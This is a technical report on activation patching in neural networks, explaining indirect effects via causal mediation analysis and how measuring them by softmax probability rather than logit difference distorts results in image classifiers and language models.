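# Measuring indirect effects in activation patching by the probability of the correct class, and what averages over images hide

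## What is activation patching, and what is an indirect effect?

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability for finding out which internal parts of a neural network affect a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, the numbers that its layers compute along the way. She then runs it on a second input, overwrites a chosen activation with the stored one, and records how the output changes. The method was developed mostly on language models, but it also applies to image classifiers, where one obvious score is the probability of the correct class. If swapping in one layer's activations raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.55, the layer has an indirect effect of 0.35 on that image. The layer's mean indirect effect is the average of these effects over many images.

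### From an image to a probability

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. A network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, outputs 1,000 of them. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the highest one is the network's prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

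With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on all three logits, so the correct class can gain probability because its own logit rose or because the other logits fell. The same change in logits also moves the probability by different amounts depending on its starting value.

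Many patching experiments on images use a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch's token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-by-16 squares gives 196 tokens. The network puts a class token, which starts out the same for every image, in front of these and adds to each token a vector that encodes its position.

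The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation that precedes each step, the arithmetic is:

z′ = attention(z) + z

z_next = MLP(z′) + z′

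Both steps add to their input rather than replace it, so each token carries a running sum of the layers' contributions. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, calls this sum the residual stream, a term from work on language models. After the last layer, a classification head converts the class token's vector into logits.

Early layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, so replacing the whole stream at any layer, for every token, with values from another image produces that other image's output. We learn nothing about any particular layer from this. An informative patch replaces less, such as one token's vector or what a single attention step adds to the stream. The later layers then work on a mixture, with the patched part from one run and everything else from the other.

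### The three runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe activation patching as three passes through the network. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers* (2023), a small study from an MIT deep-learning course, applies the procedure to images. The model in that study often misclassified photographs after their colour was removed. For example, it classified a grey deer as a cat.

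1. In the clean run the network processes the original colour photograph. The researcher stores the activations and notes the probability of "deer".
2. In the corrupted run the network processes the greyscale copy, and she notes the probability of "deer" again.
3. In the patched run the network processes the greyscale copy once more, but at one chosen place she overwrites the activation with the stored one from the colour photograph. Everything downstream then runs as usual, and she notes the probability a third time.

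If the probability of "deer" recovers in the third run, the patched activation contained information that the greyscale copy lacked and that the rest of the network could still use.

The choice of corruption determines what an experiment can find. A greyscale copy keeps the animal's outline and the scene's layout, so patching against it finds components that respond to colour and misses those that handle only shape. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example for language models, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the prompt's language.

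An indirect effect is always relative to a particular way of corrupting the input, and its size can also depend on which corruption is used. When Zhang and Nanda traced factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped the subject for a similar one.

### Total, indirect and mean indirect effects

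Write p for the softmax probability of the correct class. For image i and layer l:

TE(i) = p_clean(i) − p_corrupted(i)

IE(i, l) = p_patched(i, l) − p_corrupted(i)

mean IE(l) = (1/N) Σ_i IE(i, l), over N images

The total effect (TE) is how much the corruption lowers the probability of the correct class, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much one patch raises it again. Suppose the correct class, deer, has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the patched run. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, so the patch recovered half of the lost probability. If the same layer has indirect effects of 0.10 and −0.03 on two other images, its mean over the three is 0.14. The negative value means that patching in the clean activation made the correct class slightly less probable on the third image than it was in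 the corrupted run.

The total effect is the same whichever layer a researcher patches, because it is measured without patching. The layers' indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. A patch at layer 4 changes what layers 5 to 12 compute, so part of the recovery credited to layer 4 can be counted again in the indirect effects of later layers.

### Denoising and noising

The runs above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how far the output falls. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

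Noising and denoising can give different effects for the same layer, so they are not interchangeable. Suppose that putting the greyscale activation into the colour run of the deer lowers the probability of the correct class only from 0.90 to 0.80. Noising then gives the layer an effect of 0.10, where denoising gave 0.35. Both numbers are correct, because the colour activation was enough to repair much of the damage in the greyscale run, but replacing it had little effect when the rest of the colour information was in place.

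Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between denoising and noising with logic gates. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both work correctly. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores the output, and noising A does no harm because B is enough. Some language models have this kind of redundancy in backup attention heads (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer), which take over when the usual head fails.

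A component late in the network can also have a large denoising effect even if most of the computation happened earlier. In a toy example from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the two words, the head and the neuron as important, because corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects both words and the head's output, so restoring it is enough to recover the completion, while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

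### Where the definitions come from

Direct and indirect effects come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its result. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, online 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Part of the drug's total effect therefore runs through aspirin, the mediator.

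Measuring the direct part is fairly easy in principle: fix everyone's aspirin intake and vary the drug. The indirect part is harder, because no variable exists that one could hold fixed to shut off the direct route. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. In symbols, with x for treatment, x* for no treatment, Z for the mediator and Y for the outcome, the natural indirect effect for one individual is

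Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

Pearl's definition becomes the patching formula given above when x is the clean image, x* is the corrupted image, Z is the activation and Y is the probability of the correct class. In the definition, Y can be any outcome the investigator cares about, and Pearl averaged its expected value over a population. He used plain differences, which he described as by far the most common choice, but he mentioned ratios and proportional differences as alternatives when he defined the size of a direct effect.

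Pearl also showed that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models, but may not in other models. In the deer example, the indirect effect was 0.35. The direct effect is the change in probability from switching the greyscale photograph to colour while holding the layer at its greyscale value. The noising run gave a probability of 0.80 under this condition, so the direct effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The two effects sum to 0.95, well above the total effect of 0.70. The total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from colour to greyscale with the layer held at its colour value. For the deer, that reverse direct effect is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the total is 0.35 − (−0.35) = 0.70.

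In medicine, the natural indirect effect is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how much aspirin the same patient would take both with and without the drug. Repeating a trial on the same people is rarely feasible, so statisticians need extra assumptions even to estimate an average. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural networks do not have this problem. A researcher can run a network on the same input any number of times, under any intervention, and so can compute the indirect effect for each image. Averaging over images is therefore a choice about how to present the results.

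Vig and colleagues brought the framework to language models to study gender bias. Their outcome was the probability of the word that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the word that fits it. For "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They scored effects as proportional changes because the raw ratio varied so much from one sentence to the next. The total effect here was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set a single neuron to the value it had with "man". For attention heads, they used other sentences and changed "she" to "he". They repeated the analysis with a difference of probabilities and with two measures of distance between distributions, and reported that their findings held up.

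Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) brought the plain difference in the probability of the right answer to prominence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they called their procedure causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted them by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, and restored one internal state at a time. Their total effect is the clean probability of "Seattle" minus the corrupted probability, and their indirect effect is the probability after restoration minus the corrupted probability. Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The strongest state in the middle of the network, at layer 15 on the last subject token, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. At that token, MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6. This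 difference was the main evidence for their claim that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts. The MIT course study used the same measure for images, with the photograph's class in place of "Seattle".

### Which direction is the "natural" one?

Authors disagree about which patching direction measures Pearl's "natural indirect effect". In his formula, the input stays at its reference value and only the mediator takes its treated value. If the clean image is the treatment, that is denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow another tradition, which goes back to work by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992. That tradition uses "pure" indirect effect for Pearl's quantity and "natural indirect effect" for the version with the input held at its treated value, which is noising. They prefer this convention because noising is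 more common in current work on transformers. By their account, the noising effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction term. For the deer, this sum is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25.

Statisticians don't use these terms uniformly either. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) treats "natural" and "pure" as synonyms and lists a "total" indirect effect separately, while *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, a statistics paper from 2007, allows the natural indirect effect to take either treatment level as its reference. Some of the confusion comes from the word "treatment". If the corruption is the treatment and the clean image is the reference, Pearl's formula describes noising, with the sign reversed.

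In the rest of this report, "indirect effect" means the denoising quantity, p_patched − p_corrupted, unless stated otherwise. We label noising results as noising, and use the term "natural" only where a cited work uses it.

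## How has this measure been used on image classifiers?

*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, the MIT course project that is the source of the grey deer above, makes the most direct use of a mean indirect effect on images. The students averaged the change in the correct class's probability over 1,000 photographs. Most later vision studies instead score patches with logits or keep a separate result for each image.

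### The greyscale study

The students used a ready-made vision transformer with 12 layers, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as deer, cat and automobile. For each photograph, they patched activations from the colour run into the greyscale run, one layer at a time. They then averaged the indirect effect over the photographs for each layer.

The students patched every token at once, in windows of three layers. The result for layer 4, for example, comes from restoring layers 3, 4 and 5 together. They also tried single layers and reported that these had no "unique effect" on the output. Following earlier work on language models, they considered a window necessary for a noticeable effect, although windows can exaggerate how much a layer matters. Neighbouring windows share two of their three layers, so a peak at layer 4 could be due to layer 3 or layer 5.

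The average effect was largest at layer 4 and in the final layers. The students suggested that layer 4 is close enough to the input to retain the colours, yet far enough from it for the model to have identified which tokens matter. They attributed the late peak to the final layers' direct connection to the output. They did not test either explanation. They also showed curves for a few single images, some of which differed from the average. For the deer, earlier layers mattered more and later layers less. For an automobile, layer 6 had a stronger effect than layer 4.

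This student project covers one model, one dataset and one kind of corruption, and the write-up omits much of what a reader would need to judge the averages. The students report no confidence intervals or measure of spread, and they don't say how many of the 1,000 images peaked at layer 4. They also don't report the average total effect, so we can't tell what share of the lost probability any window restored. They acknowledge that the model still classified some greyscale copies correctly, but they don't say how many. Such images matter because they have little probability to recover. If the model gives "deer" a probability of 0.99 in colour and 0.95 in grey, restoring all of the lost probability adds only 0.04 to the sum.

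### What did the students patch?

The write-up defines a hidden state as the token values after a given layer. Taken literally, this definition is inconsistent with the curves the students describe.

Restoring the whole residual stream for every token at any layer reproduces the clean output, so every layer's indirect effect would equal the image's total effect. Each of the 12 layers would score 0.70 on the deer. The average over 1,000 images would also be the same at every layer, equal to the mean total effect. Restoring a window of three layers would give the same result, because the last restored layer overwrites the changes from the first two.

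The students must have patched something narrower than the whole residual stream, because their curves rise and fall. It was most likely the output of the attention step, since they refer throughout to "attention heads" and "attention layers". Suppose, to simplify, that the residual stream is a single number. In the colour run it is 10 before a layer's attention step, which adds 3 to make 13. In the greyscale run it is 4, and attention adds 1 to make 5. Patching the colour run's attention output into the greyscale run gives 4 + 3 = 7, a partial recovery whose size depends on what attention does at that layer, whereas patching the whole stream gives 13.

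Other narrow patches fit the results less well. If the students had restored the image tokens but not the class token, early layers should have recovered nearly everything and the last layers very little, because the classification head reads only the class token. If they had restored only the class token, the effect should have grown towards the end of the network, with no separate peak at layer 4. The remark that single layers had "no unique effect" could describe twelve identical results, which restoring full hidden states would give, or twelve results too small to tell apart. The second reading seems more likely, because the students compared their result with Meng and colleagues' findings.

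If the researchers patched attention outputs, their study covers only half of each layer and leaves out the MLP steps, which had the larger effects when Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL.

### Tokens in different images do not correspond

Meng and colleagues could average over prompts token by token because words have roles. Every one of their prompts has a last subject token, whatever its position in the sentence. Images have no such labels. The token in the fifth row and eighth column of the grid may cover an antler in one photograph and sky in the next, and an average over that position would mix the two. The students gave this as their reason for patching all tokens together. They could compare layers across images but gave up any information about where in the image the effect came from. (The class token is an exception, since it has the same role in every image.)

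Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, got around the problem by making their own images. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, and they placed each shape so that it exactly filled patches of the model's grid. They therefore knew which tokens held which object. In their basic experiment, the clean image contains a square and a rectangle and the corrupted image contains only the square. Three denoising patches gave three different patterns:

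- Patching the rectangle's activations into the place where it was missing changed the count from one to two, but only in early layers.
- Patching the square's activations also changed the count to two, in the middle layers, even though the square is in both images. By that depth its token must have picked up some information about the total.
- Patching the class token changed the count only in the final layers.

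Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs of images and report that the patterns are general, though they don't say how many pairs followed them.

The same cue can appear in different positions in different photographs, so Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, gave each image its own mask, which marks the area of a cue that the classifier relies on. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds, so a classifier can learn to use the background as a shortcut. They replaced the background and then patched the tokens under the mask from the altered run into the original run, which is noising. In early layers, this patch reproduced most of the effect of changing the background in the image itself, but in later layers it stopped working. In a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, the median depth at which it stopped was 57% of the way through the network, and the middle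 half of the images fell between 50% and 65%.

Both studies found that the tokens lying over an object or background lose their influence in later layers. By then the class token has presumably collected the relevant information from them. So if the students' patches included the class token, as "all tokens" implies, the late peak in the greyscale study may come mostly from that token rather than from how late layers process colour in the rest of the image.

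Convolutional networks, an older design, slide small filters across the image. Each filter performs the same operation at every position, so it is the same component in every image, and a researcher can patch its entire output. Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a Stanford student project, patched one filter at a time in the network GoogLeNet, using 256 photographs from ImageNet. Their corrupted inputs were adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see that make a model give a wrong label. On a typical image, a single filter stood out, with an effect about 0.20 above the average filter's on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Across the 256 images, 184 different filters had the largest effect on at least one image. Even when Rathi and Yu kept the photograph fixed and changed only the wrong label that the attack aimed for,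 they found 54 different top filters. The same filter can therefore have different effects on different images, and an average over images can hide this.

One can also avoid the problem by not averaging. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) make a separate map for each image, showing which parts of it support a given class. For each patch of the photograph, their method, CAAP, copies the activations of the 3-by-3 block around that patch into a run on a blank white image. It copies them in every layer from the first to about two-thirds of the way through the network. The class's score in this mixed run becomes the patch's value on the map. Izadi and colleagues left out the later layers, where tokens mix in information from the rest of the scene, because including them made the maps worse.

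The paper tested CAAP's maps in two ways. One test deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how far the class score fell. The other started with a blurred image, revealed those pixels first, and measured how far the score rose. On the two tests combined, CAAP beat nine other methods on three of four large vision transformers and came second on the fourth. The paper notes that the map measures each patch's effect separately and doesn't fully capture how patches work together.

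### Which score suits which question?

The CAAP paper doesn't state clearly whether its class score is a probability or a logit, but probability is the better reading. The text uses the ambiguous term "prediction score", while the overview figure labels the output as a softmax probability. The deletion and insertion tests also track a quantity with the same symbol, which the paper reports in percentages and calls model confidence. The score is the mixed run's own value, with no baseline subtracted, so strictly speaking it isn't an indirect effect. Subtracting the blank run's score wouldn't change the ranking of patches within one image, because that score is the same for every patch.

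The choice between probability and logit can change how patches rank. A patch that raises the logits of "cat" and "lynx" equally may add little to the probability of "cat". Probability is a sensible score for finding which parts of an image make the model pick "cat" over everything else. Within one image, every patch starts from the same baseline, but an average over images combines results from different baselines.

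Logit differences suit experiments with two known answers. Huang and Chang plotted the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one". Rathi and Yu used the difference between the logits for the original label and the attack's target label. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compares the logits for two colour words in a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The researchers keep the image fixed and change only whether they prompt the model for the colour in the picture or for the colour it has learned to associate with the object.

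The greyscale study has no such natural pair. The model classified the grey deer as a cat, but the wrong class will differ for other photographs, and there is none for those the model still classified correctly. Comparing only two classes can also miss part of the result. When Huang and Chang used a clean image with three shapes and a corrupted one with a single rectangle, patching the rectangle's token raised the model's count to two but never to three. The difference between the logits for "three" and "one" would not show that the model answered "two", so the predicted class has to be reported as well.

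Wang and Lu used only the logit of the class that the model predicted for the original image. This fits their question of how much a cue supports that prediction, and it needs no rival class. They divided each image's result by its total effect and left out images with small total effects. Some models have no fixed list of classes. *Where To Look?* (2026) applies patching to the image-processing part of vision-language models and scores each patch by how far it restores the similarity between an image and a text description.

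### Images that the model gets wrong

Using a score based on the correct answer means assuming that the clean run favours that answer. Two studies from 2026 report results for cases where it doesn't.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied why vision-language models report objects that aren't in the picture. They asked five models 1,000 yes-or-no questions each, added noise to the image tokens, and restored one attention or MLP step at a time. Their indirect effect has the same form as the one used here, but it replaces probability with the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one, which suits questions with only two answers.

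In each model, Liu, Zhong and colleagues identified a group of components with larger effects when the model answered correctly. The group's average effect was positive on those questions (0.13 to 1.59, depending on the model) and negative on questions where the model hallucinated (−0.07 to −1.08). They explain that restoring a component pulls the output towards the clean run's answer, which is wrong when the model hallucinates. The change of sign therefore comes largely from how they scored the effect, and it doesn't mean that the components had stopped passing on what they pass on in the clean run. The evidence is stronger for a second group, whose effects were larger during hallucination. Weakening those components reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, while weakening randomly chosen components didn't help.

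*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure closest to the greyscale study's. It corrects mistakes in vision transformers that classify medical images, and uses patching to decide which layers to edit. For each misclassified image, it adds noise to the image tokens, restores the MLP activation at one layer, and measures how much the probability of the correct label recovers. It then selects the three layers with the largest effects for that image, rather than averaging over images.

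Here the model misclassifies every clean image. Suppose it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.10 on the clean image and 0.15 after noise is added. Fully restoring the clean state would then lower the probability to 0.10, so a layer that scores well has moved the output away from the clean run's answer. It is unclear why such a layer would be responsible for the mistake. Editing the selected layers fixed 92 of 93 errors on a set of skin images and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not compare these layers with randomly chosen ones, so this success is weak evidence that patching found the right layers.

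The greyscale study may have the same problem on a smaller scale. The students scored the true class on all 1,000 photographs, and they don't say whether they first removed the ones the model misclassified in colour. For a misclassified photograph, a negative indirect effect may only mean that the patch restored the model's original mistake.

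## What does softmax do to the size of an effect?

Softmax shrinks changes in probability near 0 and 1, so the size of an indirect effect depends on how probable the correct class was before the patch as well as on what the patch did.

### From margin to probability

Write S for the sum of the exponentials of all the wrong classes' logits. The probability of the correct class c is then

p = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + S)

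Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_c) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = z_c − ln S

The quantity m is the margin. Solving for it gives m = ln(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of the correct class. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, S is 2.72 + 1.00 = 3.72, so the margin is 2 − ln 3.72 = 0.69 and the probability is 0.67. A margin of zero means a probability of 0.5.

Differentiating shows how fast the probability moves when the margin changes:

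dp/dm = exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m))² = p(1−p)

This slope peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The table shows how a patch that adds 2 to the margin changes p.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.46 |
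| 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

The same change in margin changes the probability about 30 times as much in the middle row as in the top or bottom row. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in language models, too, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In their example from GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the logit difference rises modestly around layer 17, while the probability jumps and then levels off.

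Softmax also changes how patches compare within one run. Starting from a margin of −6, a patch that adds 3 to the margin has about eleven times the effect on probability of a patch that adds 1 (0.045 against 0.004). Starting from a margin of 4, it has one and a half times the effect (0.017 against 0.011). The first patch adds three times as much to the margin in both cases, so probability exaggerates the strongest component's lead when the starting probability is low and understates it when the starting probability is high.

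The size of the effect also depends on the number of classes. If a model assigns equal probability to ten classes, the correct one starts at 0.10, and a patch that adds 2 to the margin raises it to 0.45. With 1,000 classes, the correct one starts at 0.001, and the same change in margin raises it only to 0.007.

Effects that add up in margins may not add up in probabilities. For example, say the corrupted run has a margin of −4, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 to the margin, whether or not the other is restored. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the correct class by 0.10, but restoring both raises it by 0.48. That is 0.28 more than the sum of the separate effects, an interaction that softmax creates.

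Softmax also explains part of the gap between noising and denoising in the deer example. The denoising effect is 3.5 times the noising effect when measured in probability (0.35 against 0.10), but only about twice the noising effect when measured in margins (1.59 against 0.81).

Whether softmax distorts an effect depends on the question. Probability is the right scale to measure how much a layer changes the model's output confidence, but there is reason to prefer a scale closer to the logits to measure how much the layer contributes to the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but cannot easily add 0.20 to a probability. They accept that this is only approximate, since a component's output can depend on what earlier layers have done.

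### How large or small can an effect be?

The patched probability must lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the corrupted probability gives the limits of the indirect effect:

−p_corrupted ≤ IE ≤ 1 − p_corrupted

The same limits hold for a mean indirect effect, with the average corrupted probability in place of p_corrupted.

If a strong corruption leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.02, no component can have an effect below −0.02, however strongly it suppresses that class. A patch that adds 2 to the margin raises the probability by 0.11, while one that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 0.017. On a plot of all the layers, a reader could easily mistake the harmful component for one that does nothing.

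A weak corruption reverses the problem. If the correct class still has a probability of 0.95, no component can score above 0.05, but a harmful one can score as low as −0.95. This happens with photographs that a model still recognises confidently in greyscale.

Some experiments use very strong corruptions. The noise that Liu, Zhong and colleagues added reduced their vision-language models' accuracy to chance, but they measured effects by logit difference, which has no lower limit. If a corruption left an ImageNet classifier guessing evenly among its 1,000 classes, the correct class would have a probability of 0.001, so the lowest possible effect in probability would be −0.001.

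The noising effect, p_clean − p_patched, is also limited, because it must lie between p_clean − 1 and p_clean. If the clean run gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, disabling a harmful component can raise that probability by at most 0.01.

### Zhang and Nanda's experiments

Zhang and Nanda tested whether these limits affect results in practice. To their knowledge, their 2023 paper was the first systematic study of how metrics and corruption methods change the outcome of activation patching. All their experiments used language models.

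One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that take part in this task, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against that earlier work. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number), lower the model's score for the correct name.

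Zhang and Nanda corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time and averaged the effects over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

Measured by probability, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to score below −0.027 to be detected. The corrupted runs gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, although it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability. Logit difference detected both harmful heads. Both metrics detected the same five helpful heads, so the choice of metric here affected only which harmful heads were detected.

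Zhang and Nanda then added random noise to the second name instead of swapping it. The correct answer kept an average probability of 0.13, and both harmful heads were detectable when effects were measured by probability. This fits the explanation that the floor had hidden head 11.10, but doesn't confirm it, because noise also disturbs the model in other ways. Under noise, head 0.10 also appeared harmful by this measure, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

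A more drastic corruption replaced all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob [...], Carol". The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. The probability metric now detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still detected both.

Probability can also miss helpful heads. In another version, Zhang and Nanda replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names and left the second "John" in place. Logit difference detected three helpful heads and both harmful ones, but probability detected only one helpful head, 9.9. The floor can't explain the two missing helpful heads. A likely cause is the exaggeration described above. When the starting probability is low, the strongest head's effect becomes much larger than the others, which raises the standard deviation and therefore the threshold for detecting the other heads.

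### Where does a model recall facts?

The metric also changed the results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had argued that the model retrieves facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts, restored MLP outputs at each token in windows of five layers, and summed the effects over all layers. They compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens.

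| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle subject tokens, in probability | The same ratio, in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a swapped subject, the last token appears far more important than the middle ones when measured by probability, but only about as important when measured by logit difference. With noise, the two metrics rank them in opposite orders. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters.

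This result is harder to interpret than the one for head 11.10, because there is no independent account of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It shows that the apparent concentration at the last token depends partly on the metric, but it doesn't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

Probability did better than logit difference in one of the smaller experiments, where the task was to complete the documentation of a Python function and the corruption was random noise. Logit difference picked out more than a dozen combinations of head and token position, including several with negative effects. Probability picked out only two heads, 3.0 and 3.6, which earlier work had found to be directly responsible for copying the answer. A metric that exaggerates the strongest effects can help when those are the ones that matter.

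On another task, which asks for a year later than a given one, measuring effects by logit difference revealed the same four heads that earlier studies had identified. Measuring by probability revealed only three of them. That experiment replaced the given year with another rather than adding noise.

### Can dividing by the starting probability help?

A low corrupted probability limits the effect, but dividing by that probability can make increases look much larger than decreases. The result is a proportional change, so a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 counts as −73%. A proportional change can't go below −100%, but it has almost no upper limit when the starting probability is small. From a margin of −6, adding 2 raises the probability by more than 600%, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 86%.

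Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J on arithmetic using a metric from earlier work that includes the proportional change in probability. When they swapped the numbers in the prompt, the metric produced an extremely sharp peak. They traced the peak to the denominator, the correct answer's probability on the corrupted prompt, which was so small that dividing by it magnified the differences between layers. The magnification was much smaller when they corrupted the prompt with noise, which left the correct answer with more of its probability.

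### What has later work confirmed or disputed?

Zhang and Nanda recommended against measuring effects by probability because doing so can miss harmful components. Their evidence comes only from denoising in language models of up to six billion parameters. The limits on the effect follow from arithmetic and apply to any classifier, but this evidence doesn't show how often they hide something important in an image model.

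Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle later reached a similar view in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared metrics in four language models before looking for the components that distinguish living agents from objects, and chose an average logit difference partly because the probability-based alternative showed "numerical compression". But unlike a study with a single correct class, they averaged the probability over roughly 400 to 450 nouns in each group. Since all probabilities sum to one, that average can't exceed about 0.0025, so some of the compression must come from the averaging. They also compared how well the metrics separated clean from corrupted prompts, not which components each metric detects.

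Not all activation patching studies use logit difference, although *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes it as standard. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) defines the indirect effect of an attention head as the change in the probability of the expected answer, and averages it over prompts and datasets. It aims to find heads that push a language model towards the right answer, so the floor on negative effects matters less, but saturation can still change how the helpful heads compare.

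*Beyond Patching* (2026) gives a reason to keep probability as an additional measure. It reports the probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, arguing that this difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts than raw logit differences. A shared range is useful, but it still limits how far a component can lower the difference. If the corrupted run gives the clean answer a probability of 0.03 and the corrupted answer 0.90, the difference is already −0.87, so a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.13.

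Research on images has not yet settled how much the choice between probability and logit difference matters. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) patched two vision-language models and described these two measures as the most common. They used probability for whole attention and MLP steps and logit difference for single heads. Because they applied the two metrics to different components, their results don't allow a direct comparison.

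### Temperature and calibration

Probability effects also depend on the overall scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, leaves their order unchanged, so the model predicts the same class for every image. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5.

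Adjusting the softmax temperature T changes the indirect effects but not the activations inside the network. The table shows two patches in a two-class classifier, where dividing the logits by T also divides the margin by T.

| Margin before and after the patch, at T = 1 | Effect at T = 2 | Effect at T = 1 | Effect at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

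Sharpening the probabilities enlarges one effect and shrinks the other, so no single correction factor can undo the change. Dividing by the total effect doesn't generally undo it either, although it does when effects are measured as logit differences, because sharpening scales those all by the same factor.

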